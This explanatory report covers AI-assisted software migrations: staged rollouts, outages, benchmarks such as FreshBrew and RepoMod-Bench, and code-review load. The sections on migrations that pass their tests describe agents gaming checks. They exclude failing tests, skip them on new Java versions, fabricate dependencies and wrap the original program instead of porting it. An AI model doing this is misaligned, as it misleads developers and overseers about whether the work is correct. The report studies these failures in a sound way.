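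To measure how well this works, Google chose 245 past commits in which people had fixed a build or test for Arm, undid each one, and asked the agent to repair the resulting failure. In October 2025 the agent succeeded 30% of the time, using the same Gemini 2.5 Flash variant that had sorted the commits. The success rate was 73.5% in a December 2026 update to Ranganathan and Dobson's post, with a combination of Gemini 3.1 Pro and a specially trained Gemini 3 Flash. If the set still contains 245 commits, the agent now repairs 180 of them, up from about 74.

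The evaluation may be easier than real work because Google undid one commit at a time, so the rest of the code had already moved to Arm and might contain hints. Christopher and colleagues also warn that a repair can be wrong without failing a test. In the shop's case, a test might compare the hash of customer 7 with a stored value. That test would correctly fail on Arm, but an agent could make it pass by storing a second expected value for Arm, and customers would still lose their baskets. Like other repair agents, CogniPort can start only after a failure.

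### How CHAMP releases a program step by step

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version to a small share of its machines or users, watches what happens, and then expands the release. Google's teams did this by hand for the first large systems on Arm and for the two largest widened identifiers. Google had more than 100,000 applications to consider, too many to arrange meetings with all the owners, so it built the Continuous Health Monitoring Platform (CHAMP) to run the releases automatically.

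CHAMP takes over once a project's release package contains a build for each processor:

1. It starts a few copies of the program on Arm machines while the others continue on x86.
2. It compares the two groups. The signs of trouble include more crashes, more failed requests between programs, and much slower work.
3. If the Arm copies look healthy, it moves more copies, then more of the jobs that use the program, then more cells, which are Google's groups of jointly managed machines.
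4. If the Arm copies look worse, it marks the job as unsuitable for Arm, so that it runs only on x86, and files a bug report for the owners.
5. After 30 days it tries again automatically.

The x86 copies act as a control group. If a surge of visitors causes errors, it should affect both groups, whereas someone comparing this week with last week might blame the new version. Neither the owners nor Google's migration team need to know beforehand which x86 behavior the program relies on, because if it crashes without some undocumented feature, the crash will reveal the dependency.

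The retry is useful because many programs share libraries, so fixing one library may fix dozens of programs without any work by their owners. But if a fault depends on timing, the retry may succeed by luck even though the fault remains.

CHAMP compares failure rates but does not check whether an Arm copy and an x86 copy give the same answer to the same request, so in that respect it is weaker than the delivery program's differential testing. The shop's program would pass, because it returns an empty basket as quickly and successfully as a full one. The shop could catch the fault by also tracking a business figure, such as the share of returning customers whose baskets are empty, but somebody would have to think of that figure first.

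### How often programs had to go back

Christopher and colleagues report that a series of automatic changes to applications on a standard release system raised the share of those applications that had qualified for Arm from 4.8% to 59.6%. In early testing, 1.8% of the applications had to return to x86. The rate fell to 1% after engineers fixed some bugs, and to less than 0.8% in the final phase.

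These rates suggest that the earlier work on tests and shared libraries had removed most of the obvious failures. Automating the trial was still worthwhile because, at 0.8%, about 240 of another 30,000 applications would need to be rolled back, and nobody could identify them in advance. The share of programs that behave differently on Arm may be higher, since a rollback happens only when the monitoring registers a problem. Google does not need CHAMP for new chips that keep the same instruction set, because the differences are usually minor.

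Google had moved about 30,000 packages by October 2025. The December 2026 update reports a total of roughly 60,000, including Search, YouTube and Gmail. These packages account for around 75% of the processor time on Google's servers, though they can run on either kind of chip. The update doesn't include a new rollback rate.

### Rare events

A gradual release reveals a fault only if the fault occurs often enough to stand out from normal failures. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally fails, and the new version also fails on one request in 100,000 that the old version would have handled. In a first stage of 100,000 requests, about 100 will fail anyway, and chance alone often moves that number by ten in either direction, so one extra failure would not stand out. After 100 million requests, the normal number is 100,000, give or take about 300, and the extra 1,000 are easy to see, but those requests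 have already failed. Crashes are easier to detect because a healthy program may have almost none.

Sending more requests to a new version won't reveal a fault if the faulty code never runs. On May 29, 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to its cloud services are within their limits. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the new version was released region by region, but the code that later failed never ran during the release because it needed a particular kind of policy change to trigger it. On June 12, someone made such a change. The code could not handle the resulting error, and Google's cloud services began to reject requests. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* describes tens of thousands of reports of problems with Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services.

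Google had released the program gradually, but the policy data replicates around the world almost instantly, according to the copy of the incident report posted by Ventrata, a customer. Every region therefore received the trigger at about the same time, two weeks after the program's release.

This was a new feature, not a migration, but a migrated program can also contain code that doesn't run during a trial. For example, a trial of `price-report` that ended in November would not reveal a fault in the year-end chart. Google also reported that the new code lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on one piece of code separately from the release. With a flag, Google could have turned on the new checks in one region and triggered them there on purpose.

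### Failures that appear in another system

Monitoring usually covers the program that changed, so it can miss a failure in a program that relied on the old behavior, which may belong to another team. Cloudflare had such a failure on November 18, 2025, two months before its incident with the order of DNS answers. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces it to a gradual change in database permissions.

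The change let users see details of some tables that they could already use but that had not appeared in listings. One program queried a table's columns without specifying the database. Before the change, the query returned each column once. Afterward, it also returned the columns of the table's underlying copies, and the program wrote all of them into a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize bots. The file grew from about 60 entries to more than 200. The software that handles web traffic had a limit of 200, so it stopped with an error, and many websites that use Cloudflare became unreachable.

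The database itself was healthy, and its new answers were more accurate than the old ones. Comparing error rates on updated and older database machines would not have revealed a reason to stop the change.

The gradual release made the cause harder to find. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was good or bad depending on which part of the database handled the query. So the network recovered and then failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Each bad file went to every machine in the network within minutes, so a change that had reached only part of the database affected traffic everywhere. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30, almost three and a half hours after the change.

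Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old traffic-handling program to a new one, for unrelated reasons. The new program returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks a visitor as a likely bot. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away real people. A comparison based only on errors would have missed the old program's failure.

### Data that stays wrong after a rollback

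Osmani advises companies to give agents more freedom where a mistake would affect few people, show up quickly and be easy to undo. In CHAMP, changes to the programs themselves are easy to undo. Google can safely move a release package forward or back because it contains nearly everything the program needs. But the package does not contain the data the program has written.

If the shop's Arm copies run for an hour before CHAMP withdraws them, the baskets they saved will still be in the wrong databases. Engineers would have to move those baskets, and could find them only if they had recorded which copy wrote each one. Sometimes the right value is lost, as when a program rounds each customer's balance and saves over the old figure. An early alarm limits the damage, but the shop needs a backup or a list of changes to reverse it.

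*Google automates dual-write database migration to Spanner* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Google's finance engineers moved to the Spanner database. Their programs wrote every change to both the old database and Spanner while the engineers checked that the contents remained identical. An AI coding tool, Antigravity, made the necessary edits to more than 30 of the components that read and write data. Because the old database stays complete, the company can return to it without losing the latest entries. Comparing the databases also reveals differences in how they store a value, such as a date or a fraction of a cent. It would not reveal a mistake that the program made before writing, because both databases would then hold the same wrong number.

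### Dependents outside the company

Bloomberg and Google own the machines they monitor. A company whose software runs on other people's computers may still receive counts of how often people use a feature, but these counts don't measure how much people need it.

Google's Chrome browser team relied on such counts when it decided to remove XSLT, a language from 1999 that turns raw data into a readable web page. The team knew what to count because XSLT is a documented feature. Freed and Röttsches (2025), in *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*, put its use at about 0.02% of page loads and argue that the aging code behind it exposes all users to security holes. The team also examined about 220 sites that might break. Its proposal, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, reports that roughly 72% still worked without XSLT, which leaves about 60 that did not.

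Chrome planned to remove XSLT in stages. It began warning developers in October 2025 and planned to turn XSLT off in test versions on March 10, 2026, and for ordinary users on November 17, 2026. Organizations that asked for more time could keep it until August 2027.

Five days before the March stage, a router manufacturer asked for XSLT support to be kept. In *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture*, Kharichev (2026) explained that the company's systems had used XSLT for their control pages since 2011. Many of its devices stay in use for 7 to 15 years and cannot receive updates. Someone might open a router's control page only twice a year, which barely registers in a count of page loads, but without that page the owner may be unable to repair a broken connection.

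Mason Freed, of the Chrome team, doubted the damage would be so severe. Programs that exchange the raw data would be unaffected, and a company that can edit its pages can add one line to load a replacement for XSLT. For devices that nobody can update, users can install a browser extension that does the same job. Chrome shows a warning with a link to a search for such extensions, but each router owner still has to understand the warning and act on it.

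## Migrations that pass their tests and are still wrong

The last check on a migration is usually a gradual release, after the build and the tests. Companies often tell a coding agent to make the build succeed and the tests pass, but an agent can do both and still change what the program does.

In the British shop's upgrade to Java 17, for example, an agent could edit the date in the failing test instead of restoring the old format. It could also set the build tool to skip the test, or remove the feature along with its test. None of these shortcuts would keep the shop's old orders readable.

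Reward hacking is when a system meets the measure of success without doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of it in test files, including weaker assertions, rewritten expected outputs and added instructions to skip a test. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up projects wrote fake versions of missing dependencies, which made the tests pass. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but did not stop it, and some broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small.

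### How FreshBrew tests Java upgrades

May, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *FreshBrew*, measured how often agents' Java upgrades pass in this way. They started with the 30,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub that use the build tool Maven, then narrowed the list:

| Condition | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Builds and passes its tests on Java 8 | 6,554 |
| Does not already build on Java 17 | 1,746 |
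| Has measurable test coverage | 1,214 |
| Has tests that run at least half of its lines | 284 |
| Has a license that permits reuse | 228 |

Almost three-quarters of the projects that worked on Java 8 also built on Java 17 without changes. FreshBrew leaves these out, so its tasks are harder than a typical upgrade. Its projects also have better tests than most, which makes mistakes easier to detect.

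The agent could read and edit files, search the web and run the build, for up to 100 steps. Its prompt told it to make the build and the tests pass and forbade it to delete tests or comment them out. An upgrade had to pass three gates:

1. The project compiles on the new version of Java.
2. The original tests pass.
3. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

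The third gate limits how far test coverage can drop, because an agent can avoid a test failure by removing the test. To set the limit, May and colleagues classified 50 attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, while drops of more than 5 points consistently came from reward hacking. The gate misses many other cases of reward hacking, which lowered coverage by less than 5 points.

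### Results by model

The results for Java 17 are below. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of apparent successes that failed the coverage gate.

| Model or tool | Compiled | Tests also passed | Coverage also kept | Apparent successes that failed the last gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 15% |
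| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25% |
| Arcee AI Coder-Large | 51.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 59.2% | 18.0% | 15.9% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% | 22% |
| OpenRewrite (rules only) | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Across the seven models, about one in six upgrades that passed the tests failed the last gate. The overall share was the same for Java 21, but o3-mini's share was 46% and DeepSeek-V3's was 43%. Each model had only one attempt per project, so small differences may be due to chance.

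The agent framework may also matter. When May and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in a different one, 8% of its apparent successes failed the last gate instead of 17%. None of OpenRewrite's apparent successes failed that gate, but it finished few upgrades. Its makers designed it to save developers time, and it could not analyze 69 of the 228 projects.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents complete more upgrades. *VulnBump* (2026) asks agents to replace vulnerable dependencies while keeping the build and tests working. Claude Code passed every check on 42% of the major-version upgrades without help, and a specialized agent did so on 81%. All three agents in the study failed on 23 upgrades, mostly to new major versions of frameworks such as Spring Boot.

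Reward hacking also seems to have become rarer in the newest models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined tasks that models had passed on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. It confirmed reward hacking in 73% of 49 tasks for Claude Fable 5 but in 11% of 36 for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% of 104 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks are not migrations, and the models ran in different configurations, so these rates cannot replace FreshBrew's, but they suggest that its rate of one in six may be too high for current models.

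### Three upgrades with a passing build

The prompt banned deleting tests, but a model could still avoid them in other ways. When two tests in the project DaisyDiff failed on Java 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the build settings to exclude both from the test run. This arguably followed the prompt's wording, since the model neither deleted the tests nor commented them out.

In native-lib-loader, a failing test assumed that Java's application class loader, which finds a program's classes, was a `URLClassLoader`. That was true in Java 8, but the Java specification never guaranteed it, and Java 9 changed it. The test therefore needed an edit, but GPT-4.1 changed it to skip on newer versions of Java, which left the code it was meant to check untested.

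An agent can also get a false pass without changing a test. After o3-mini upgraded ddd-leaven-v2, the program could no longer find the component that tracks order shipments. The program caught and logged the resulting exception, so the test passed. The agent accepted that result, but test coverage had fallen because the component's code no longer ran.

### What a coverage gate catches

Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and its tests run 8,000 of them. An agent makes one of these changes to get rid of a failing test:

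| Change | Lines run / total lines | Coverage | Passes the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes tests that alone run 600 lines | 7,400 / 10,000 | 74.0% | No |
| Excludes tests that alone run 400 lines | 7,600 / 10,000 | 76.0% | Yes |
| Removes a 1,000-line module and its tests, which ran 700 of those lines | 7,300 / 9,000 | 81.1% | Yes |
| Changes the expected result in a test | 8,000 / 10,000 | 80.0% | Yes |

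Removing the module raises coverage because its lines also disappear from the total. May and colleagues write that removing a module would lower coverage, but that happens only if the module was better covered than the rest of the program. Even if the tests had run all 1,000 of its lines, coverage would fall only to 77.8%. Dividing the covered lines by the original number of lines would catch the removal in either case, though it could also penalize an agent for tidying up code.

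Counting the tests is another safeguard. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent gets no credit if any group of tests runs fewer cases than it should. *SWE-CHAIN* overrides the project's test settings during grading, which would defeat an exclusion like the one in DaisyDiff. Neither method detects a changed expected result if the grader runs the agent's version of the test. Engineers could detect some weakened tests by planting faults in the program. If a test used to fail when they broke a function and now passes with the same fault, someone should check what changed in the test.

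The simplest defense is to run an untouched copy of the original tests. This works only when none of them needs to change, and the class-loader test had to be changed.

### Tests that have to go

One kind of migration at Google involves deleting tests. Google runs thousands of experiments on its products, each controlled by a flag, a setting that selects between two versions of a feature. When an experiment ends, the flag often stays in the code. Nikolov and colleagues describe using Gemini to remove flags whose values have not changed for a long time, along with the code that can no longer run.

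Suppose a shop once charged €3 for gift wrapping and tested making it free. The flag `free_wrap` is now permanently on. Another flag, `express`, still controls a €5 delivery charge. Three tests calculate the price of a wrapped €20 gift:

| `free_wrap` | `express` | Expected price | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | €23 | Delete the test, because this case can no longer occur |
| On | Off | €20 | Keep the test but remove the `free_wrap` setting |
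| Off | On | €28 | Remove the `free_wrap` setting and expect €25 |

A ban on deleting tests would block the cleanup, since the €23 test checks for a price the shop no longer charges. But a rule that allows deleting any test that sets `free_wrap` to off would also allow deleting the €28 test, which may be the only one that checks the express charge. Deleting that test might lower coverage by only one line.

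Google finds the flag in the program with a text search, but developers often give it a slightly different name in the tests. So the model reads both the program and the tests, and marks the matching test flag with a comment. A second prompt removes the flag, the dead code and the tests that no longer apply. Google already had a rule-based tool for C++, but it missed some cases, and the engineers wanted a method that worked in any language.

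According to Nikolov and colleagues, the model correctly deletes tests that set a flag to an impossible value. Tests that mix several flags are difficult for people too. Google relies on these tests failing, and then the model or a reviewer tries to repair them. The repair could hide a mistake in the cleanup. If the cleanup had accidentally removed the express charge as well, the program would return €20, and the model might copy that figure into the test. Nikolov and colleagues give no error rate for the flag cleanup.

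### Large programs and unfinished ports

When an agent rewrites a program in another language, it may start with an empty folder. The new version can then lack a feature because the agent stopped before writing it.

Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMod-Bench*, gave agents 21 open-source programs to rewrite and hid the tests from them. The 11,616 tests use each program only from outside, through commands or web requests, so they work on both versions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and their results fell sharply with the size of the original:

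| Lines in the original | Programs | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 7 | 66.9% |
| 50,000 or more | 11 | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the new versions built successfully, as did the skeleton models that single agents wrote in Google's JAX study. The agents often stopped early on large programs. A port of Taskwarrior, a to-do list manager, needed at least 52 commands, but the agents typically wrote 10 to 12. They had four hours per program but used between 16 and 39 minutes on average, so lack of time does not explain the omissions.

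More attempts helped only where the first one was nearly complete. In an earlier trial, Claude Code worked on ten programs five times each, continuing from its previous version each time. Its average score rose from 66.6% to 77.6%, but its score on Taskwarrior rose only from 19.9% to 21.1%.

Size is only part of the explanation. Some of the largest programs also need specialized knowledge, such as symbolic mathematics, and a single mistake can break a fairly small port. In one version of tokei, which counts lines of code, an off-by-one error made 96% of the tests fail.

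A high score can be misleading too. In an earlier trial without a ban on shortcuts, OpenAI's Codex passed 99.5% of the tests. But for five of the ten programs, it had written a wrapper, a small program that runs the original and returns its output. For two more, it used outside libraries or existing projects. Comparing outputs cannot detect a wrapper, because the original program produces both outputs. After Li and colleagues banned such shortcuts in the prompt, they found no more. A grader can also check the running program. For example, Multi-step SWE reads the version of the Rails web framework from the running application rather than from the project's settings file.

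### Tests that share the port's mistakes

*CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu et al., 2026) uses the term "silently unfinished port" for a port that looks complete but lacks required behavior. One cause is having the same agent write both the new program and its tests. Suppose the shop's old delivery program adds €5 for island addresses, and the agent overlooks that rule. Its Rust version charges €6 for an island parcel instead of €11, and its test expects €6. The test passes, and it will fail if someone later corrects the charge.

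Habibi and colleagues cite earlier research that found that generated tests tend to record what a program does, even when that is wrong. In a migration, tests generated from the old program are useful because they work as characterization tests, but tests generated from the new program can record a porting mistake as correct behavior.

CodeMeepo, which its creators developed while at Microsoft, checks a port against tests that exist before the work begins. It divides the job into milestones, each of which must also pass the tests for the earlier ones. The agent that writes the code sees a report of the failures but not the tests. At the end, another agent compares the old and new code component by component. If it finds something missing, the system adds a milestone for it and resumes work.

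The most realistic trial moved xcvrd from Python to Rust. This program of about 15,500 lines manages the plug-in optical modules in network switches. The researchers wrote 105 tests that run it on a simulated switch. They also tried an earlier version of the tests on a fake program that wrote only placeholder data, and it failed every test that depended on xcvrd. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model in every case, the results were:

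| System | Tests passed out of 105 |
|---|---|
| CodeMeepo | 105 |
| ReCodeAgent, another system with several agents | 53 |
| One Copilot agent | 27 |

CodeMeepo's agents repaired the port until it passed these tests, so the perfect score is weak evidence about behavior outside them. The final comparison with the old code gives more information about that. It found four missing behaviors that none of the 105 tests exercised:

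- ignoring brief signal changes when someone inserts a module
- waiting at startup until the configuration of the ports is complete
- updating the list of monitored ports while the program runs
- accepting the original command-line options

Despite its perfect test score, the new program might not have started as intended for a network operator whose startup script used one of those options. A language model makes the comparison, and Habibi and colleagues warn that it can be mistaken. It is also better suited to finding missing components than small differences inside existing ones.

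Running the original code can also help. In *XStack* (2026), seven agents had to move machine-learning projects from PyTorch to JAX, and they passed 31% of the tasks on average. Agents that ran the original experiment to the end and compared their results with it tended to pass, while those that handed in untested code tended to fail. Stronger agents may also be more likely to test their work, so comparing results may not explain the whole difference.

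### Complete migrations with hidden differences

Less cheating would not remove most of the failures in the largest of these studies. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, gave eight models 20 migrations, such as rewriting a C library in Rust or replacing a website's framework. A language model first judged whether the new technology had really replaced the old. The researchers then compared each new program with recorded outputs of the original, using 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks. If every check passed, six agents had an hour each to find an input on which the two versions differed. The 520 runs ended as follows:

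| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| The migration was missing or incomplete | 180 |
| The migration was complete, but at least one check failed | 252 |
| Every check passed, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
| No agent found a difference | 28 |

Of the 180 rejected migrations, 30 passed every check. The old code would also pass if returned unchanged, but some of the 30 involved real work. Five were Rust versions of a text parser that copied the C code so literally that they gained none of Rust's memory safety. Two outside researchers reviewed 156 of the verdicts and agreed with 140. In 14 of the other 16, the model's verdict was stricter than theirs.

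Many of the runs in the second row came close, and 18 failed only one check. Four models that moved the same website from Vue to React all failed to preserve its home address, changing the ending from `/#/` to `/`. Hong and colleagues note that this change would break users' bookmarks and shared links.

The differences that only the six agents found were more obscure. ChartMuseum stores software packages and has two ways of handling an upload. The old version read the upload's type up to the first space or semicolon, while the new one stopped only at a semicolon, so one extra space could send an upload to the wrong handler. Whoever wrote the fixed checks had not known about this behavior. In another case, the old program accepted a time with a comma before the fractional seconds, but the new one treated the whole value as text.

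The number of differences found depends on which agent searches for them. Agents running Claude Opus 5 found one in more than half of the 88 migrations that had passed every check, while the other agents each found one in about a quarter. Without the two stronger agents, 46 migrations would have survived the search instead of 28, and a better search might reject more. The study did not test Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra as migration agents, so their success rate may be higher.

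### Incidents in production

Few failures of AI-made migrations in live systems are publicly documented. The regressions in Bun's rewrite are well documented, but no primary account appears to attribute a major outage to an AI-made upgrade or migration. The closest case is Spotify's faulty dependency upgrade of September 2026, but Spotify was automating such upgrades before it used AI, so a model may not have been involved.

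Amazon's store had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that it was caused by an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not by faulty AI-written code.

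Tech Brew (2026) relays two other reports. The Financial Times blamed a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025 on Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had deleted and recreated part of its environment. Amazon disputed this and blamed human error. Business Insider obtained an internal document that linked a store outage to the Q coding assistant. AWS's Java upgrade tool was part of a product named Q, but this does not show that an upgrade was involved.

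Other incidents often cited as AI failures are not evidence about edits to code with many dependents. For example, Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an engineer lost a database while using Claude Code to update a website. That is a reason to limit an agent's access to live data.

In November 2026, a series of outages hit US banks, airlines and government services. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency blamed the outages on rushed patches for security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some of the failures to the patches. In both accounts, AI's role was to find the flaws, which put companies under pressure to change their software quickly.

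Microsoft's outage that month is the best documented. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the company's initial report. In July, Microsoft installed a fix on the servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. The fix was in use worldwide for more than three months before the bug caused the outage, which cut off users of Outlook and Teams. Any tests Microsoft ran before the release evidently did not reproduce that load. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved.

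*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. This survey figure does not show how many outages each organization had, or whether they came from migrations or new features.

To trace a failure to an AI-made migration, outsiders would need to know which tool wrote the faulty lines, what people changed afterward, which checks the code passed and which dependent failed. Companies rarely publish these details together. Google's and Amazon's accounts of their migrations give the number of changes and the hours saved, but not the number of faults that appeared after release. Google did publish how many programs had to move back from Arm to x86, but that figure does not separate AI-written changes from others.

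Even complete records might not show whether the model or a developer introduced a fault. In Google's identifier migration, for example, developers edited many of the model's changes. Many of the failures described here, such as a missing island charge or a wrong daily total, would also cause no outage, so a company would learn of them only if a customer complained or someone checked the figures.

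## Getting thousands of changes reviewed and accepted

The owners of dependent code may know about behavior that no test covers. Suppose a migration of `price-report`, the program that emails prices to a bank's traders, deletes `backfill.py` because no log shows it running. The build and tests pass, but an owner who used the script to rebuild lost reports after an outage will see the deletion in the pull request and object.

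Owners also check a migration by running it. For example, a Java upgrade can change how dates are displayed. The pull request does not show this, but an owner who opens an old order in the new version will see the error. Reading and running the code both take time, and most owners did not ask for the migration. If pull requests arrive faster than owners can read them, reviewers leave some for months and approve others after barely looking at them.

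### When reviewers fall behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

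For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. About 39 of the 100 received a comment and 61 did not, compared with about 65 and 245 of the 310. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number without a comment roughly quadrupled.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that it misses many defects, because teams revert a change only after noticing a problem. If nobody noticed that a daily total was slightly wrong, for example, the change that caused the error would not be counted.

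Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers were asked how often they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, compared with before AI-assisted coding began. Of those who answered, 47% said more often and 19% said less often. Subtly incorrect code had become more common, according to 40%, and less common, according to 26%. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have caused a fault in how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realized only after merging it.

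Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, since the developers with the most to review may have been the first to try them.

### Bloomberg's two campaigns

Both studies cover code changes of every kind. Bloomberg has published the results of two campaigns that consisted only of migrations. One moved C++ projects from an internal build system to CMake, a widely used one. The other was the change in Python packaging for which Bloomberg consulted production logs. Corchero and colleagues counted the pull requests opened by April 30, 2026, and recorded what had happened to them by June 30:

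| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate repositories | About 6,700 | About 1,900 |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

In both campaigns, the most common outcome was no response from the owners. Neither migration had a deadline. The owners had to review, test and deploy the change and would be blamed if it failed, while the benefits were spread across the company and would come later. Some of the undecided pull requests will probably still be merged, because owners were merging the C++ ones at a steady rate two months after the last one opened.

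Of the pull requests that owners decided on, they merged 81% of the C++ ones but only 33% of the packaging ones. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how far an error can get before a check catches it. In the C++ pipeline, the model reads the old build file and lists its contents in a fixed format, and a conventional program writes the new file from that list. If the model leaves out a required entry, a format check fails. If it lists the wrong library, the build will usually fail, and the project's unit tests run after that. All these checks run before an owner sees the pull request.

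In the packaging pipeline, the model writes the new configuration itself. If it chooses the wrong package, the owner may not find out until they deploy and run the program, and then the work has to start over. An owner who knows this has good reason to wait before accepting the change.

The campaigns also differed in other ways:

- The C++ projects fell into a few similar groups, so a repair for one often worked for many. The Python projects fell into 18 categories with many special cases.
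- The C++ campaign started earlier.
- Owners may have considered a change to build files less risky.
- Bloomberg assigned a part-time engineer to help with reviews of the C++ changes.

Two campaigns are too few to separate these effects. Some of the late errors were also avoidable. The packaging pipeline did not run each project's own tests before opening a pull request, and one developer complained that the change had broken some of those tests. Bloomberg now plans to run them first.

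Owners who rejected the pipeline's packaging changes often completed the migration themselves later. This happened in 34 of the 51 repositories with rejected changes, and 14 of those 34 reused most of the pipeline's changes. A common reason for starting a new pull request was that developers could not add edits to the one the bot had opened. Counting these 34 would roughly double the number of completed packaging migrations, but it would include some work that owners might have done without the pipeline.

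For migrations that an owner can verify only by deploying, Bloomberg is considering waiting until a team asks for the change. The owner would then review it when they have time to test it.

### Google's JUnit migration

Google kept unanswered changes from piling up by producing fewer changes. Several of its teams had thousands of test files that used JUnit 3, an old version of the Java testing framework. Converting a file to JUnit 4 is simple for a person, but there were too many unusual cases to automate the work with rules alone. Nikolov and colleagues report that a model converted 5,359 files in three months, changing more than 149,000 lines. Google then sent the changes to the tests' owners in small sets.

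That is about 410 files a week. The model could have produced more, but Google limited its weekly output to what reviewers could handle. About 87% of the generated code went into the codebase unchanged.

The 87% measures what reviewers accepted, which may differ from what was correct. JUnit 3 runs every test method whose name begins with "test", while JUnit 4 runs the methods annotated with `@Test`. If the model omits the annotation from one method out of twenty, the file compiles and the other 19 tests pass, but the twentieth no longer runs. A reviewer who has already read many similar files could easily miss this, although comparing the number of tests run before and after would reveal it. Google prompted the model to add the annotations, but Nikolov and colleagues do not report how often it failed to.

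### Central approval and the owners' knowledge

Google can also send a large-scale change to a global approver instead of the code's owners. Whoever proposes such a change first writes a short document on its purpose and likely effects, and a committee of about a dozen people decides how to proceed. According to Wright, Google now asks local owners only when a review needs their knowledge of the code, not just their permission. Owners can't veto a change, but they can question it or appeal to the committee.

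The migration to Arm processors went from owner approval to central approval in stages. Christopher and colleagues give the share of owners who refused:

| Stage | Refusals |
|---|---|
| After about 300 packages | 5% |
| After about 600 more | 0.6% |
| Final phase, with central approval | None |

Refusals fell from 5% to 0.6%, or from about 15 to about four, which shows that owners became more willing to accept the changes. Christopher and colleagues attribute this to careful choice of programs, growing trust in the automation, and messages that answered likely objections in advance. The final figure of zero is not evidence of greater willingness, because Google no longer asked each owner for approval. The published account does not give the owners' reasons for refusing, so it is unclear whether any early refusals prevented a fault.

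Central approval saves a lot of time because one expert can study the migration once, learn how it usually goes wrong, and look closely only at edits that don't fit the usual pattern. If each owner reviews a single edit, hundreds of people have to learn the same background. The team that wants to remove the old system also has more reason to finish the migration than owners who gain little from it.

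But the central approver knows the migration better than the programs being changed. In the toy store that marks new toys with negative identifiers, the approver expects to see `int id` changed to `long id`. The bug is in the next line, which still shifts the number by 31 places, as if it were a 32-bit `int`. The pattern-matching tool would approve the edit, but someone who had worked on the "new" badge might remember how the mark is stored.

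Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, has written rules for when a migration can bypass code owners. *Chrome Large Scale Changes* requires a proposal for most migrations that split into 30 or more changes. Before making any edits, the author must consult an expert who has the authority to stop the whole migration. If the migration is low-risk and uncontroversial, a committee can grant global approval, which lets the author bypass the owners of each directory, but a second person must still spot-check and approve the changes. Without global approval, the changes go to local owners, who can refuse them if they have a good reason.

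These rules depend on someone recognizing the risk at the start. Enabling Arm for a project was a good candidate because it usually took one line, the program could still run on x86, and Google's CHAMP system would move it back there if it crashed more often. Widening an identifier looks just as simple in the code, but it can leave numbers in a database that are too large for the old program to read.

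### Spotify's Honk

The scripts in Spotify's older maintenance system cut migration time from nearly a year to under a week for 70% of the company's software components, but the remaining 30% had too many special cases for the scripts to handle. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) presents Honk, the coding agent Spotify built for those cases.

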